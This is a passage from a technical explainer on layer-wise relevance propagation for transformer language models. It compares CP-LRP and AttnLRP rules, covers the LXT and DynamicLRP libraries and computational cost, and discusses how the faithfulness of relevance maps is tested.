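| Second value | 0.358 | 0.179 |
| First score | 0 | −0.210 |
| Second score | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.238 | 0.409 |

Under CP-LRP, each value receives its whole contribution. AttnLRP halves these contributions and gives the other halves, 0.440 and 0.179, to the attention weights. Together the weights hold 0.619. The softmax rule then gives the first score

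2 × (0.4404 − 0.8808 × 0.6192) = −0.210

and the second score zero, because the rule multiplies by the score itself.

The sign is negative because the first token's value, 1, is lower than the head's output. Raising the token's score from 2 to 2.1, for example, takes weight away from the value of 3 and lowers the output from 1.238 to 1.218. The first token therefore contributes positively through its value and negatively through its score. AttnLRP then splits the −0.210 equally between the first token's key and the attending position's query.

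The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. The weights carried 0.619 into it and −0.210 came out, so the remainder absorbed 0.829. Only about a third of the original 1.238 continues backward. Arras and colleagues state that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance, whereas You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving it locally. The product rule does conserve it locally, but the softmax rule does so only if the remainder counts as a recipient. Achtibat and colleagues count it, following Bach and colleagues, who treated a bias as an extra unit. Either way, the token scores no longer add up to the logit.

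When a head attends almost entirely to one token, that token's weight is close to 1 and its bracket in the formula is close to zero, so nearly all the relevance sent to the weights disappears. The values still receive their half. A head that copies information from one token therefore passes back about half as much relevance under AttnLRP as under CP-LRP, while the residual stream around it loses none.

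The relevance of an individual score also depends on any constant added to all the scores, even though that constant doesn't affect the head's output. Scores of 0 and −2 produce the same weights and output as 2 and 0, but the softmax rule now gives zero to the first score and −0.210 to the second. The total is the same, but the negative relevance has moved to the other token. This makes the relevance of a single key harder to interpret than that of a single value.

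### Normalisation

RMSNorm, which Llama uses, divides a vector by its root mean square. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both contain the step

fⱼ(x) = xⱼ / g(x)

where g measures the size of the whole vector. Doubling the vector doubles g as well, so the output hardly changes. The linear terms of an expansion at x must therefore almost cancel. Take the vector (3, 1) under RMSNorm, with a relevance of 1 on the first output. The first input receives 0.1 and the second −0.1, so the total falls from 1 to zero.

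For LayerNorm, the remainder absorbs a fraction Var / (Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the vector and ε is a small constant inside the square root. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99 per cent for a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, but their formula gives 99.9999 per cent. Llama also normalises the final hidden state before the unembedding, so a naive expansion would lose almost all the relevance at the first step backward.

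Ali and colleagues avoided this by treating g as a constant. Normalisation then scales each number separately, and the identity rule applies:

Rᵢ = R′ᵢ

AttnLRP uses the same rule. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from an expansion around zero, where each output depends only on its own input, so the remainder can be assigned to that input too. The derivation fits the rule into the framework without showing that the approximation is close. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is about 1,000, whereas a vector with a variance of 1 is scaled by a factor of about 1. Holding g constant also ignores the effect of a very large entry, which raises g and shrinks every other entry but receives no relevance for doing so.

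The remaining parts of LayerNorm (subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned weights) are linear, so the epsilon rule applies to them. A learned offset absorbs relevance like any other bias.

### Expert routing

The router in a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral keeps only the highest-scoring feed-forward networks, or experts, for each token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax:

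Σᵢ Softmax(TopK(W_g x))ᵢ · FFNᵢ(x)

A mixture-of-experts layer has the same form as an attention head, with the experts' outputs in place of values. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the experts' outputs and half to the routing weights, then uses the softmax rule and the epsilon rule to propagate the routing half back through the gating matrix W_g. The extended version of CP-LRP holds the routing weights constant and propagates all the relevance through the experts.

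Neither variant explains why the router left an expert out, because TopK removes that expert before the softmax. A word might have changed which experts the model used, but its relevance would reflect only how the router weighted the experts it kept. In the extreme case where the router keeps only one expert, that expert's softmax weight is always 1, so under AttnLRP the half of the relevance sent to the router disappears.

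### CP-LRP or AttnLRP?

The variants differ wherever one computed quantity scales another:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule | Epsilon rule |
| Activation function | Identity | Identity |
| Normalisation | Identity, with g constant | Identity |
| Attention weights × values | All to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax in attention | Nothing passes through | Softmax rule |
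| Queries × keys | Nothing arrives | Half to each |
| Gated feed-forward layer (CP-LRP as extended) | All to the ungated branch | Half to each branch |
| Expert routing (CP-LRP as extended) | All to the experts | Half to the experts, half to the router |

CP-LRP's treatment of products comes from 2017 work on recurrent networks. Arras and colleagues call it the "signal-take-all" rule because it assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They also note that the early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions of the feed-forward layers. Results published under the same name may therefore come from somewhat different procedures.

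The main argument for CP-LRP is that it sends no relevance into the softmax, so it loses none there and doesn't have to approximate a strongly curved function. In the worked example, a linear estimate from the slope at the actual scores is that lowering the first score from 2 to 0 would raise the output by 0.42. The true rise is 0.76, to exactly 2. You et al. identify this kind of linearisation error as one reason AttnLRP differs from leave-one-out. In their tests, which covered BERT classifiers but no decoder, skipping the softmax brought the scores closer to leave-one-out, especially in the middle and later layers.

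They also describe a structural bias. A head with uniform scores still produces uniform weights, and they argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over inputs that matter little. The formula doesn't really support this for scores of zero, because those scores receive zero relevance and the relevance that reaches their weights is lost.

The main argument for AttnLRP is that CP-LRP does not explain why a head attended where it did. Suppose a passage contains two dates, and a word in the question determines which one a head attends to. CP-LRP can trace relevance to the date that the head copied, but it assigns the question word no relevance for its effect on the query. AttnLRP can assign that relevance, and can also score individual units in the queries and keys.

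On the Everest question, Achtibat and colleagues found that CP-LRP assigned high relevance to the start-of-text marker and highlighted unrelated words such as "Context" and "attracts". This is only one example, and benchmark results vary by model. Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better on Llama 3.2, but CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2.

AttnLRP seems the better default for questions about retrieval from a prompt, since retrieval depends on queries and keys. CP-LRP is easier to interpret when the question is only what information the heads passed on. Running both is a quick check, and a word that scores highly only under AttnLRP probably influenced the output through attention scores, gates or routing.

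### Why language models do without the gamma rule

Both variants keep the epsilon rule for linear layers in language models. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, need a rule that is less sensitive to noise. Gradients in deep networks can change erratically between similar inputs, which is called gradient shattering, and methods that propagate through many layers can be affected by this noise.

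The gamma rule reduces it by giving extra weight to contributions that agree with the output's sign. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ to a positive output zⱼ, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · R′ⱼ

where z⁺ equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For a negative output, the rule favours the negative contributions instead. Setting γ to zero gives back the epsilon rule without its stabiliser, while a very large γ ignores opposing contributions altogether.

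In the earlier example, where contributions of 6 and −5.9 almost cancel, the gamma rule with γ at 0.25 assigns them relevance scores of about 4.7 and −3.7 instead of 60 and −59, and the total is still 1.

The gamma rule made a large difference in the vision transformers that Achtibat and colleagues tested, raising CP-LRP's faithfulness score from 2.53 to 6.06 on one of them. They left it out for language models because the maps there were already sparse and showed no visible noise. They hypothesise that the discrete nature of text may make these models more robust. Their main results include no language model with the gamma rule, so those results don't show whether it would help.

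There are still good practical reasons to avoid the γ rule. The best γ depends on the model and the dataset, and searching for it takes a lot of compute. The rule also weakens evidence against the target, and a contrastive map needs that evidence.

### Relevance for position encodings

Attention by itself has no information about word order, so transformers supply it with position encodings. Some models add a vector for each position to the token embedding. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use rotary encodings, which rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so attention scores reflect the distance between tokens.

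Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier rules ignore the part of a prediction that comes from position. The loss is easy to see when the model adds a position vector P to an embedding E. If one dimension has E = 3, P = 1 and a relevance of 4, the epsilon rule assigns 3 to the embedding and 1 to the position. A map that reports only the embedding's share loses the 1. In three image models, position accounted for between 9 and 22 per cent of the relevance. (Reading relevance from the sum of E and P would avoid the loss, but would mix the two sources.)

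With rotary encodings, the earlier rules treat the rotation as a fixed linear operation. They pass all the relevance of the rotated query or key back to the unrotated one, so none disappears at this step, but position gets no credit. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a second factor in a product and give it half:

R(rotation at i) = ½ R(rotated query at i) + ½ R(rotated key at i)

Every layer rotates its queries and keys again, so every layer has its own position relevance for each token. The final map adds these relevances to the embedding's relevance, keeping only the positive parts. In the two-key example, the first token's key had a relevance of −0.105. If it were a rotated key, its rotation would receive about −0.052, which the final map would leave out because it is negative.

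The paper constructs a small attention layer in which only position affects the output, to show that ignoring position can make a relevance map unfaithful. The earlier rules give both of the layer's tokens zero relevance. However, the layer uses ALiBi, a position encoding that adds a distance term to the attention scores, and leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would sum to one and, because both tokens have the same value vector, position would no longer affect the output.

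The experiments provide better evidence. Bakish and colleagues added or removed tokens in order of relevance and measured the effect on the model's output. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 and TinyLlama models to classify film reviews and used Llama 3 8B without further training. The table gives the error in their "generation" test, where lower is better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position relevance only | Both combined |
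|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 2 7B quantised, film reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

The combined method beats AttnLRP in every row, with reductions from 3 per cent on next-token prediction to 39 per cent on TinyLlama. The paper reports a 51 per cent gain for TinyLlama, but that figure matches the position-only version. It also claims better scores than AttnLRP on all metrics for the film reviews, although the combined method's error on TinyLlama's pruning test is slightly higher (4.08 against 4.03).

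The rotary rule takes half of the relevance that the query and key carry, including relevance that comes from the meaning of the words, and assigns it to the rotation. The "position only" map therefore partly shows which tokens' queries and keys mattered, which may help explain why it does so well.

Part of the improvement also comes from collecting positive relevance separately in each layer. When Bakish and colleagues removed this step on Llama 2 7B, their method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. An AttnLRP baseline that collected the positive relevance of queries and keys layer by layer, without a rule for position, would help separate the effect of this step from that of the position rule.

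The claim that the method conserves relevance also needs qualification. The proof for rotary encodings assumes that the underlying method conserves relevance, but AttnLRP's softmax rule does not. Dropping negative parts changes the total further. The resulting map may rank tokens well, but it can't show evidence against the target.

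## Software, running time and memory

PyTorch and similar libraries compute gradients by working backward through a network, which is called automatic differentiation. Small changes to a model's code turn those gradients into relevance, so LRP doesn't need a separate backward routine for each propagation rule. Arras and colleagues trace this approach to 2023 work by Eberle and colleagues, prove that it matches the explicit rules, and extend it to AttnLRP.

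### Relevance as a modified gradient

The method computes the relevance of any number x in the network as x · dx, where dx is the gradient of the target with respect to x in the modified model. The target's gradient with respect to itself is 1, so if the target is a logit, its relevance equals its value.

Linear layers need no change, because gradient times input already matches the epsilon rule there. The program never divides by the layer's output, so it needs no stabiliser.

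Normalisation, activation functions and products do need a change, which alters the gradient but not the output. In the pseudocode below, `stop` returns a value unchanged but lets no gradient through. In PyTorch, this is `detach()`.

```
# Normalisation: treat the scale g(x) as a constant
y = x / stop(g(x))

# Activation: fix the ratio of output to input
a = z * stop(act(z) / z)

# Product: let half the gradient through to each factor
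p = 0.5 * (u * v) + stop(0.5 * (u * v))
```

In the activation line, the ratio for SiLU is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so code can compute it directly and avoid dividing by zero. At z = −2 the ratio is 0.119. With an output gradient of 1, the input's relevance is −2 × 0.119 = −0.238. This equals the output, so all the relevance passes through, as the identity rule requires.

The code leaves the softmax unchanged because AttnLRP's softmax rule is gradient times input. In the earlier example with two keys, halving the gradient at the product gives the attention weights gradients of 0.5 and 1.5. The ordinary softmax gradient for the first score is then 0.881 × (0.5 − 0.619) = −0.105. Multiplying this by the score of 2 gives −0.210, the same relevance as before. For CP-LRP, the code applies `stop` to the attention weights and omits the halving.

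A complete explanation then takes a few lines:

```
x = embed(tokens)                  # track gradients for x
logits = modified_model(x)
target = logits[position, token]   # or a difference, or a sum
target.backward()
relevance = sum_over_dimensions(x * x.grad)
```

Two checks catch most mistakes. First, the modified model should produce the same logits as the original, apart from rounding. Second, the zero-bias check described earlier works for CP-LRP, but AttnLRP fails it even when the code is right, because of its softmax rule.

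### LXT

LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers) is the library that Achtibat and colleagues released with AttnLRP. It contains two implementations. The explicit one, which they used in their 2024 paper, replaces PyTorch's backward functions with functions that compute relevance. A user can swap LXT's functions into the model's source code or attach the rules at run time with the Composite class. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* recommends this implementation for debugging and for learning how the rules work.

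The efficient implementation uses the modified gradient. Arras and colleagues found that their own version of it was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original LXT on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT. Their Llama inputs averaged only 11 tokens, so the gain on a long document could be quite different.

LXT's *Quickstart* applies the changes with a single call, `monkey_patch`, which replaces parts of the model's code in memory. The rest is an ordinary forward and backward pass. The explicit version starts the backward pass from the logit's value because it propagates relevance directly, while the efficient version starts from 1 and multiplies the result by the activations. Starting the efficient version from the logit would multiply every score by the logit, flipping all the signs if the logit is negative.

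Negative logits are common in GPT-2 and, according to LXT, can flip the signs of a relevance map, especially for short prompts. LXT recommends starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen token and −1/N at every other token, where N is the vocabulary size. This contrasts the chosen token with a plain average of the vocabulary. LXT calls this equivalent to explaining the softmax output, which isn't quite right because the softmax contrast uses a probability-weighted average. Using the plain average keeps the contrast from vanishing when the model is confident, but gives a likely alternative no more weight than a very unlikely one.

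Both implementations can compute relevance for hidden units. In the efficient version, a user multiplies an activation by its gradient to get its relevance. In the explicit version, PyTorch's backward hooks (functions that run when the backward pass reaches a layer) return relevance directly. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* uses such hooks to follow a prediction through the layers of TinyLlama. The prompt mentioned five cats and three dogs and ended with "My cats love to play with my", which the model continued with "dogs". In the early layers, the start-of-text marker, part of "cats" and the earlier "dogs" all had visible relevance. In the later layers, nearly all the relevance was at the final position, and the start marker's relevance had turned negative. The resulting plot scales each layer by its own maximum, so it shows where relevance lies within a layer but not whether the total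 changed between layers.

The library's release page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental because relevance in that model is skewed towards the first token. Anyone using LXT to repeat the Qwen3-8B experiments described earlier should check how much relevance that token receives.

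Maintenance is a weakness of LXT. Its documentation describes the project as under active development, but in 2026 the release page still offers version 2.1, tested with Transformers 4.52.4 and PyTorch 2.6.0, both from the first half of 2025. LXT's patches depend on the internal layout of the Transformers library, which changes between versions, so it is safest to install the versions LXT was tested with. Other projects have extended the code themselves. For example, *Debug XAI*, a toolkit for investigating model failures, includes a copy of LXT with a configuration file for OLMo 3, which LXT's own list doesn't include.

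The terms of use also matter to companies. According to LXT, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific purposes. LXT cites its BSD-3 licence as the basis for this restriction, but the standard BSD-3 text permits commercial use, so any restriction would have to come from the patent.

### DynamicLRP

LXT needs new patches for each model family. DynamicLRP, the software from *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025), avoids this by attaching rules to 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. PyTorch records every operation in a computation graph during the forward pass, and DynamicLRP follows this graph backward, so it doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

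PyTorch's computation graph doesn't hold every value the relevance propagation rules need, because PyTorch saves only the values it needs to compute gradients. For example, the gradient of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch saves neither of them for this operation, but a rule that divides relevance between a and b needs their values.

When DynamicLRP reaches an addition whose inputs are missing, it postpones the calculation and creates a *promise*, a record of the relevance that still has to be divided. It then continues down the graph until it finds a stored value, noting each operation on the way. If an input a is the transpose of a stored matrix, for example, the program transposes that matrix to recover a, divides the relevance, and passes a's share back through the transpose. It never has to revisit any part of the graph.

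A promise may need values from several branches, and promises can nest because one addition may lead to another before either is resolved. Residual connections can also create a deadlock, in which one branch finds its value and waits for the other, but the other must pass through a node that is waiting for relevance from the first. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by searching ahead for a branch's value before propagating any relevance along it. A second run on the same architecture can reuse the paths found in the first.

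For an addition a + b, Lee and colleagues divide relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of a and b. For 6 + (−2) with a relevance of 4, this gives 3 and 1, whereas the modified gradient gives 6 and −2. Bach and colleagues used the same division as their example of a rule that conserves relevance but gives poor explanations. Every residual connection is an addition, so DynamicLRP as described can produce different signs from LXT even when all the other rules agree. The difference in signs matters most for contrastive targets, where negative scores are half of the explanation.

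DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models for text, images and sound, a coverage of 99.92 per cent (the abstract says 99.99). It covered every node in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-270m and Qwen3-0.6B. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, accounted for 24 of the 25 nodes without rules. Coverage only means that a rule exists for an operation, not that the rule is a good one.

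Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with questions whose answers are passages in a given text. The token with the highest relevance lay inside the passage the model chose for 97.5 per cent of questions with RoBERTa-large and 98.6 per cent with Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the annotated answer for 93.7 and 95.1 per cent, respectively. They compared these results with the 94 per cent that Achtibat and colleagues reported for AttnLRP, but that figure came from a larger Flan-T5 model. Neither RoBERTa nor Flan-T5 is a decoder-only model, so these numbers are weak evidence about text generation.

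The speed and memory figures come from image classifiers:

| Model and method | Maps per second | Peak GPU memory | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-b-16, DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |
| ViT-b-16, AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
| ViT-b-16, gradient times input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB | −0.003 |
| VGG16, DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB | 1.77 |
| VGG16, Zennit's LRP | 29.41 | 1.4 GB | 1.69 |

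DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP on the vision transformer and slower than Zennit, a general LRP library, on the older VGG16 network. It used more memory in both comparisons, which Lee and colleagues attribute to keeping the full computation graph. These runs used the gamma rule, which needs extra calculations. A language model needs only the epsilon rule, so LXT's efficient version should run at close to the speed of gradient times input.

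### Choosing a tool

General attribution libraries offer little ready-made support for decoders. According to Lee and colleagues, Captum, Zennit and iNNvestigate all include LRP but organise it around whole modules, so a new architecture usually needs its own rules and configuration. This design suits transformers poorly. For example, a gated feed-forward layer multiplies its two branches in an ordinary line of code, not in a module, so these libraries cannot attach a rule to the multiplication. Zennit works with LXT's explicit version, and LXT uses Zennit's gamma rule for vision transformers.

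Any library that computes gradient times input will return LRP scores for a model modified as in the pseudocode above.

| | LXT, explicit | LXT, efficient | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the rules | Custom backward functions | Changes to the forward code | Operations in the computation graph |
| Decoder support | Llama, in the documentation's example | Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, GPT-2; Qwen 3 experimental | Any model whose operations all have rules |
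| Work for a new architecture | Replace functions or assign rules to modules | Patch normalisation, attention and feed-forward code | None, unless it contains a new operation |
| Relevance of internal units | Backward hooks | Activation times gradient | Stop the propagation at a chosen node |
| State in 2026 | Kept for study and debugging | Recommended version; tested with 2025 libraries | Research code published with the paper |

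LXT's efficient version is the obvious choice for a decoder that LXT already supports. For a new decoder with familiar parts, writing the patches by hand is probably easier than it sounds, since only a few kinds of operation need changing. DynamicLRP makes more sense for comparing many unrelated architectures or working with a model whose code is hard to modify.

### What one relevance map costs

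Achtibat and colleagues give the computation for one map as O(1), measured in forward passes, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the length of the prompt or the depth of the model. Each pass still takes longer when either grows.

Memory is usually the tighter limit, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing the values at only a few layers and recomputing the rest when the backward pass needs them, which adds a second forward pass. In a model with 64 layers, a program could store 8 checkpoints and recompute 8 layers at a time. If a checkpoint takes as much space as one layer's values, the program holds about 16 layers' worth of values at once instead of 64.

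With the best checkpoint spacing, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. This growth is listed as O(√N) in the AttnLRP paper's complexity table but described as logarithmic in the accompanying text. The table is correct for the paper's procedure, which uses two forward passes and one backward pass, and LXT's documentation repeats the table's figure. Nested checkpoints can reduce the growth to logarithmic, but they require more recomputation.

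Freezing the model's weights also saves memory. LRP needs gradients only for activations, and weight gradients for a model with eight billion parameters would take another 16 GB at 16-bit precision. LXT's example code freezes the weights before the forward pass. It also puts the model into training mode, because the Transformers library enables checkpointing only in that mode. The patch sets dropout to zero so that training mode doesn't add random noise.

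#### The 2024 benchmark

Achtibat and colleagues timed AttnLRP against perturbation methods that need one forward pass per token. They used Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, contexts of 32 to 4,096 tokens, and a machine with four 40 GB GPUs. Perturbation worked on the 70-billion-parameter model at the full 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory at shorter contexts, even with checkpointing. At 16-bit precision, the model's weights alone take 140 GB of the machine's 160 GB of GPU memory, which leaves only 20 GB for everything else.

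The benchmark also reports a cost in dollars, calculated from the running time with an assumed power draw of 130 watts per GPU and an assumed electricity price of $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. This is about 8 cents an hour for all four GPUs. The cost curves therefore give no information beyond the time curves, and they leave out the price of the hardware.

The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because it predates LXT's efficient version and ran without fused attention, which greatly changes the memory requirement.

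### Fused attention, quantised weights and precision

Ordinary attention code stores an attention weight for every pair of positions. For a 10,000-token context in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 32 heads per layer, these weights take 10,000² × 32 × 2 bytes, or 6.4 GB, in each layer. All 16 layers together would need 102 GB, while the model's parameters fit in about 2 GB. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing these weights by computing attention in small blocks.

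Achtibat and colleagues turned fused attention off because their implementation needed the attention weights, but the modified gradient can be computed without them. AttnLRP halves the gradient at the product of weights and values, and again at the product of queries and keys. Because these factors are constant, the code can apply them outside the kernel, multiplying the gradient of the values by 1/2 and the gradients of the queries and keys by 1/4. For CP-LRP, the code stops the gradients of the queries and keys and leaves the gradient of the values unchanged. In both cases, the fused kernel runs its ordinary backward pass. The only loss is the relevance of individual attention weights.

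Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model from the benchmark would take about 35 GB. Achtibat and colleagues ran Mixtral with 4-bit weights while computing activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and LXT supports this too. The resulting map explains the quantised model, whose predictions can differ from the original's. Achtibat and colleagues left open how quantisation affects relevance scores.

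The choice of 16-bit format matters because relevance can grow large when contributions cancel. Bfloat16 covers a much wider range of values than float16, so it is less likely to overflow, but it keeps only two or three significant digits. If a running total in bfloat16 reaches 256, adding 1 leaves it at 256. LXT therefore converts the products of input and gradient to 32-bit numbers before summing them over a token's dimensions.

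Numerical precision seems to matter little for ranking tokens. Arras and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for most of their models and bfloat16 for the largest, and found that precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures. Their inputs were short sentences, however, so in a long context with strong cancellation it would be sensible to recompute a few relevance maps at higher precision and compare.

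### How many passes an explanation needs

You et al. call leave-one-out computationally prohibitive. How true that is depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 200, and a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. With checkpointing, LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass over the full text, so each run takes as much compute as four forward passes.

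| Explanation | Calculation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One LRP map for the whole answer | 1 × 4 | 4 |
| A separate LRP map for each answer token | 200 × 4 | 800 |
| Leave-one-out for every prompt token | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 |

LRP needs 2,500 times less computation than leave-one-out to produce a single map summed over all 200 answer tokens. If each answer token needs its own map, LRP requires a separate backward pass for each one. Leave-one-out requires no extra passes, because each forward pass with one prompt token removed gives new scores for every answer token. LRP's advantage therefore falls to a factor of 12.5, and it disappears at about 2,500 answer tokens, a length that a model can easily reach when it writes out its reasoning.

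The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

| Change to the estimate | 200 separate LRP maps | Removal | Break-even answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 10,000 | 2,500 tokens |
| Enough memory to skip recomputation and reuse one forward pass | 401 | 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Backward pass counted as one forward pass | 600 | 10,000 | about 3,300 |
| Removal reuses stored keys and values from before the gap | 800 | about 5,100 | about 1,400 |
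| Removal of 20-token sentences | 800 | 500 | 125 |
| Removal of 200-token paragraphs | 800 | 50 | about 12 |

The third row is probably more accurate than the first. The usual estimate that a backward pass takes as much work as two forward passes includes the gradients of the weights, which LRP doesn't compute. The fourth row assumes that only about half the text needs recomputing on average, because removing a token changes nothing at earlier positions.

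Removing whole sentences changes the comparison far more than any of these refinements. If the prompt has 500 sentences, 500 forward passes score every sentence for every answer token and take less compute than 200 separate LRP maps. These passes also need little memory and can run in parallel, but they can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

LRP is still much faster than removal for hidden units, because one backward pass gives the relevance of every unit in every layer, whereas removal needs a separate run for each unit. The residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B alone has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 units at each position. Processing targets in batches also saves time when a study needs relevance for many of them, for example to build attribution graphs.

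For a long prompt, LRP and sentence removal work well together. One summed LRP map takes as much compute as 4 forward passes and ranks all 500 sentences. Removing the top 50 one at a time takes another 50 passes and measures how much each affects the answer. The total is equivalent to 54 passes, compared with 500 for testing every sentence by removal, but a sentence that LRP wrongly ranks low would never be tested.

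## Testing whether the scores are faithful to the model

Using LRP to choose which sentences to remove works only if it rarely ranks an important sentence low. Nobody has a correct relevance map for a large model, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They either alter the input and record how the output changes, or check whether relevance falls on words that someone marked beforehand as the evidence. The two kinds of test can favour different methods.

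### Removing tokens in order

In the most common test, the researcher ranks the tokens by relevance and removes them one at a time, from highest to lowest, until none are left. After each removal, the researcher runs the model and records the target's value. The test is then repeated from lowest to highest. With a good ranking, the target falls quickly when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first.

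For a prompt of four tokens, the target might change as follows:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The average gap is 3.6, which corresponds to the area between the two curves. Random rankings average about zero, and reversing this ranking would give −3.6. The gap has the same units as the target, so a gap in logits on one dataset isn't comparable with a gap on another.

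This test depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 give the same result as 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a good result doesn't show that the sizes or signs are right. The test also keeps the original ranking throughout, although removing one token can change how much the others matter.

The researcher can calculate the correlation between the relevance scores and the leave-one-out scores, which takes their sizes and signs into account. The test assumes that removing one part of the context at a time is the right standard, which is doubtful when the context repeats a fact.

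### How a token is removed

A researcher can delete a token, mask it from every attention head, or replace its embedding with zeros, and these interventions affect the model differently. Deletion shifts the positions of all later tokens. A zeroed embedding leaves an empty position that can still receive attention.

The earlier example of a head with two keys shows how much the choice matters. The head's scores were 2 and 0, its values 1 and 3, and its output 1.238. Suppose that zeroing a token's embedding sets its value and its attention score to zero, as it would in the first layer of a model without biases:

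| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when masked | −1.762 | 0.238 |
| Fall in output when zeroed | −0.262 | 0.358 |
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | 0.358 |
| AttnLRP (value and key) | 0.335 | 0.179 |

Masking the first token raises the output from 1.238 to 3, because all the attention moves to the second token, which has a larger value. Both LRP variants assign the first token positive relevance, because its value contributed positively to the head's original output. LRP and leave-one-out scores can therefore have opposite signs even when both are calculated correctly.

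In a real prompt, removal also damages the text. A passage with half its words missing is unlike most of what the model saw in training, and its output may change because the text is strange, whatever the missing words meant. Huang and Chan report results that suggest how large this effect can be. They divide the change caused by partial removal by the change caused by zeroing the whole input. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was between 1.6 and 2.4 for every method they tried, and random scores reached 1.9. Removing part of the input therefore often changed the prediction more than removing all of it. (Questions on which zeroing everything had little effect may have inflated these averages.)

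Replacing a word with a plausible alternative, such as a different height in the Everest passage, avoids most of this damage. However, someone has to write the alternatives, and the result depends on which ones they choose.

### Equalising how much text each method keeps

Ranking tokens by score and removing a fixed number means that every method is tested with the same number of tokens removed. This avoids the bias that Huang and Chan found in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, such a test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 19 with gradient times input.

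Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target share π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5. To keep 30 per cent of the words on average, α has to be about 2.75, which changes the scores to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002 but keeps their order. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and measure how far the model's predicted distribution moves.

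The paper compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, including its own method and a random baseline, but no form of LRP. Its own method had the best average when the test removed high-scoring words, at 0.919 on Llama against 0.779 for random scores. On Mistral the two averages were much closer, at 0.520 and 0.499, and random scores beat every other method on one sentiment dataset. When the test kept high-scoring words, no method was clearly best. In the example curves for short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only once more than half the words remained.

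Applying this protocol to LRP requires converting signed relevance into numbers between 0 and 1. Dropping the negative scores would leave half of a contrastive map untested. One version of the protocol runs the damaged input with the original attention weights. This version seems to suit CP-LRP, which treats those weights as constants, so a comparison with AttnLRP should include results both with and without the original weights.

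### Overlap with a marked answer

If the answer to a question appears in a passage, a researcher can mark it and check where the relevance falls. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies inside the marked span. Overlap measures compare all the highlighted tokens with the marked span. If a map highlights four tokens and two of them make up the whole answer, the intersection is two tokens and the union is four, so the overlap is 0.5.

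These tests leave the input intact, but they assume that the model used the marked span. A model may have learned from its training data how high an expedition climbed, and so hardly use the passage. An overlap measure also assumes that words outside the span should receive little relevance, although the words of the question usually matter too.

#### AttnLRP's results in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues used both kinds of test when they introduced AttnLRP. Their results are dated, since newer models have replaced the ones they tested. For next-token prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMa 2-7b, the gap between the removal curves was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 9.79 for attention rollout weighted by gradients, and 7.85 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP beat its strongest competitor, a fairly simple attention method, by about 12 per cent.

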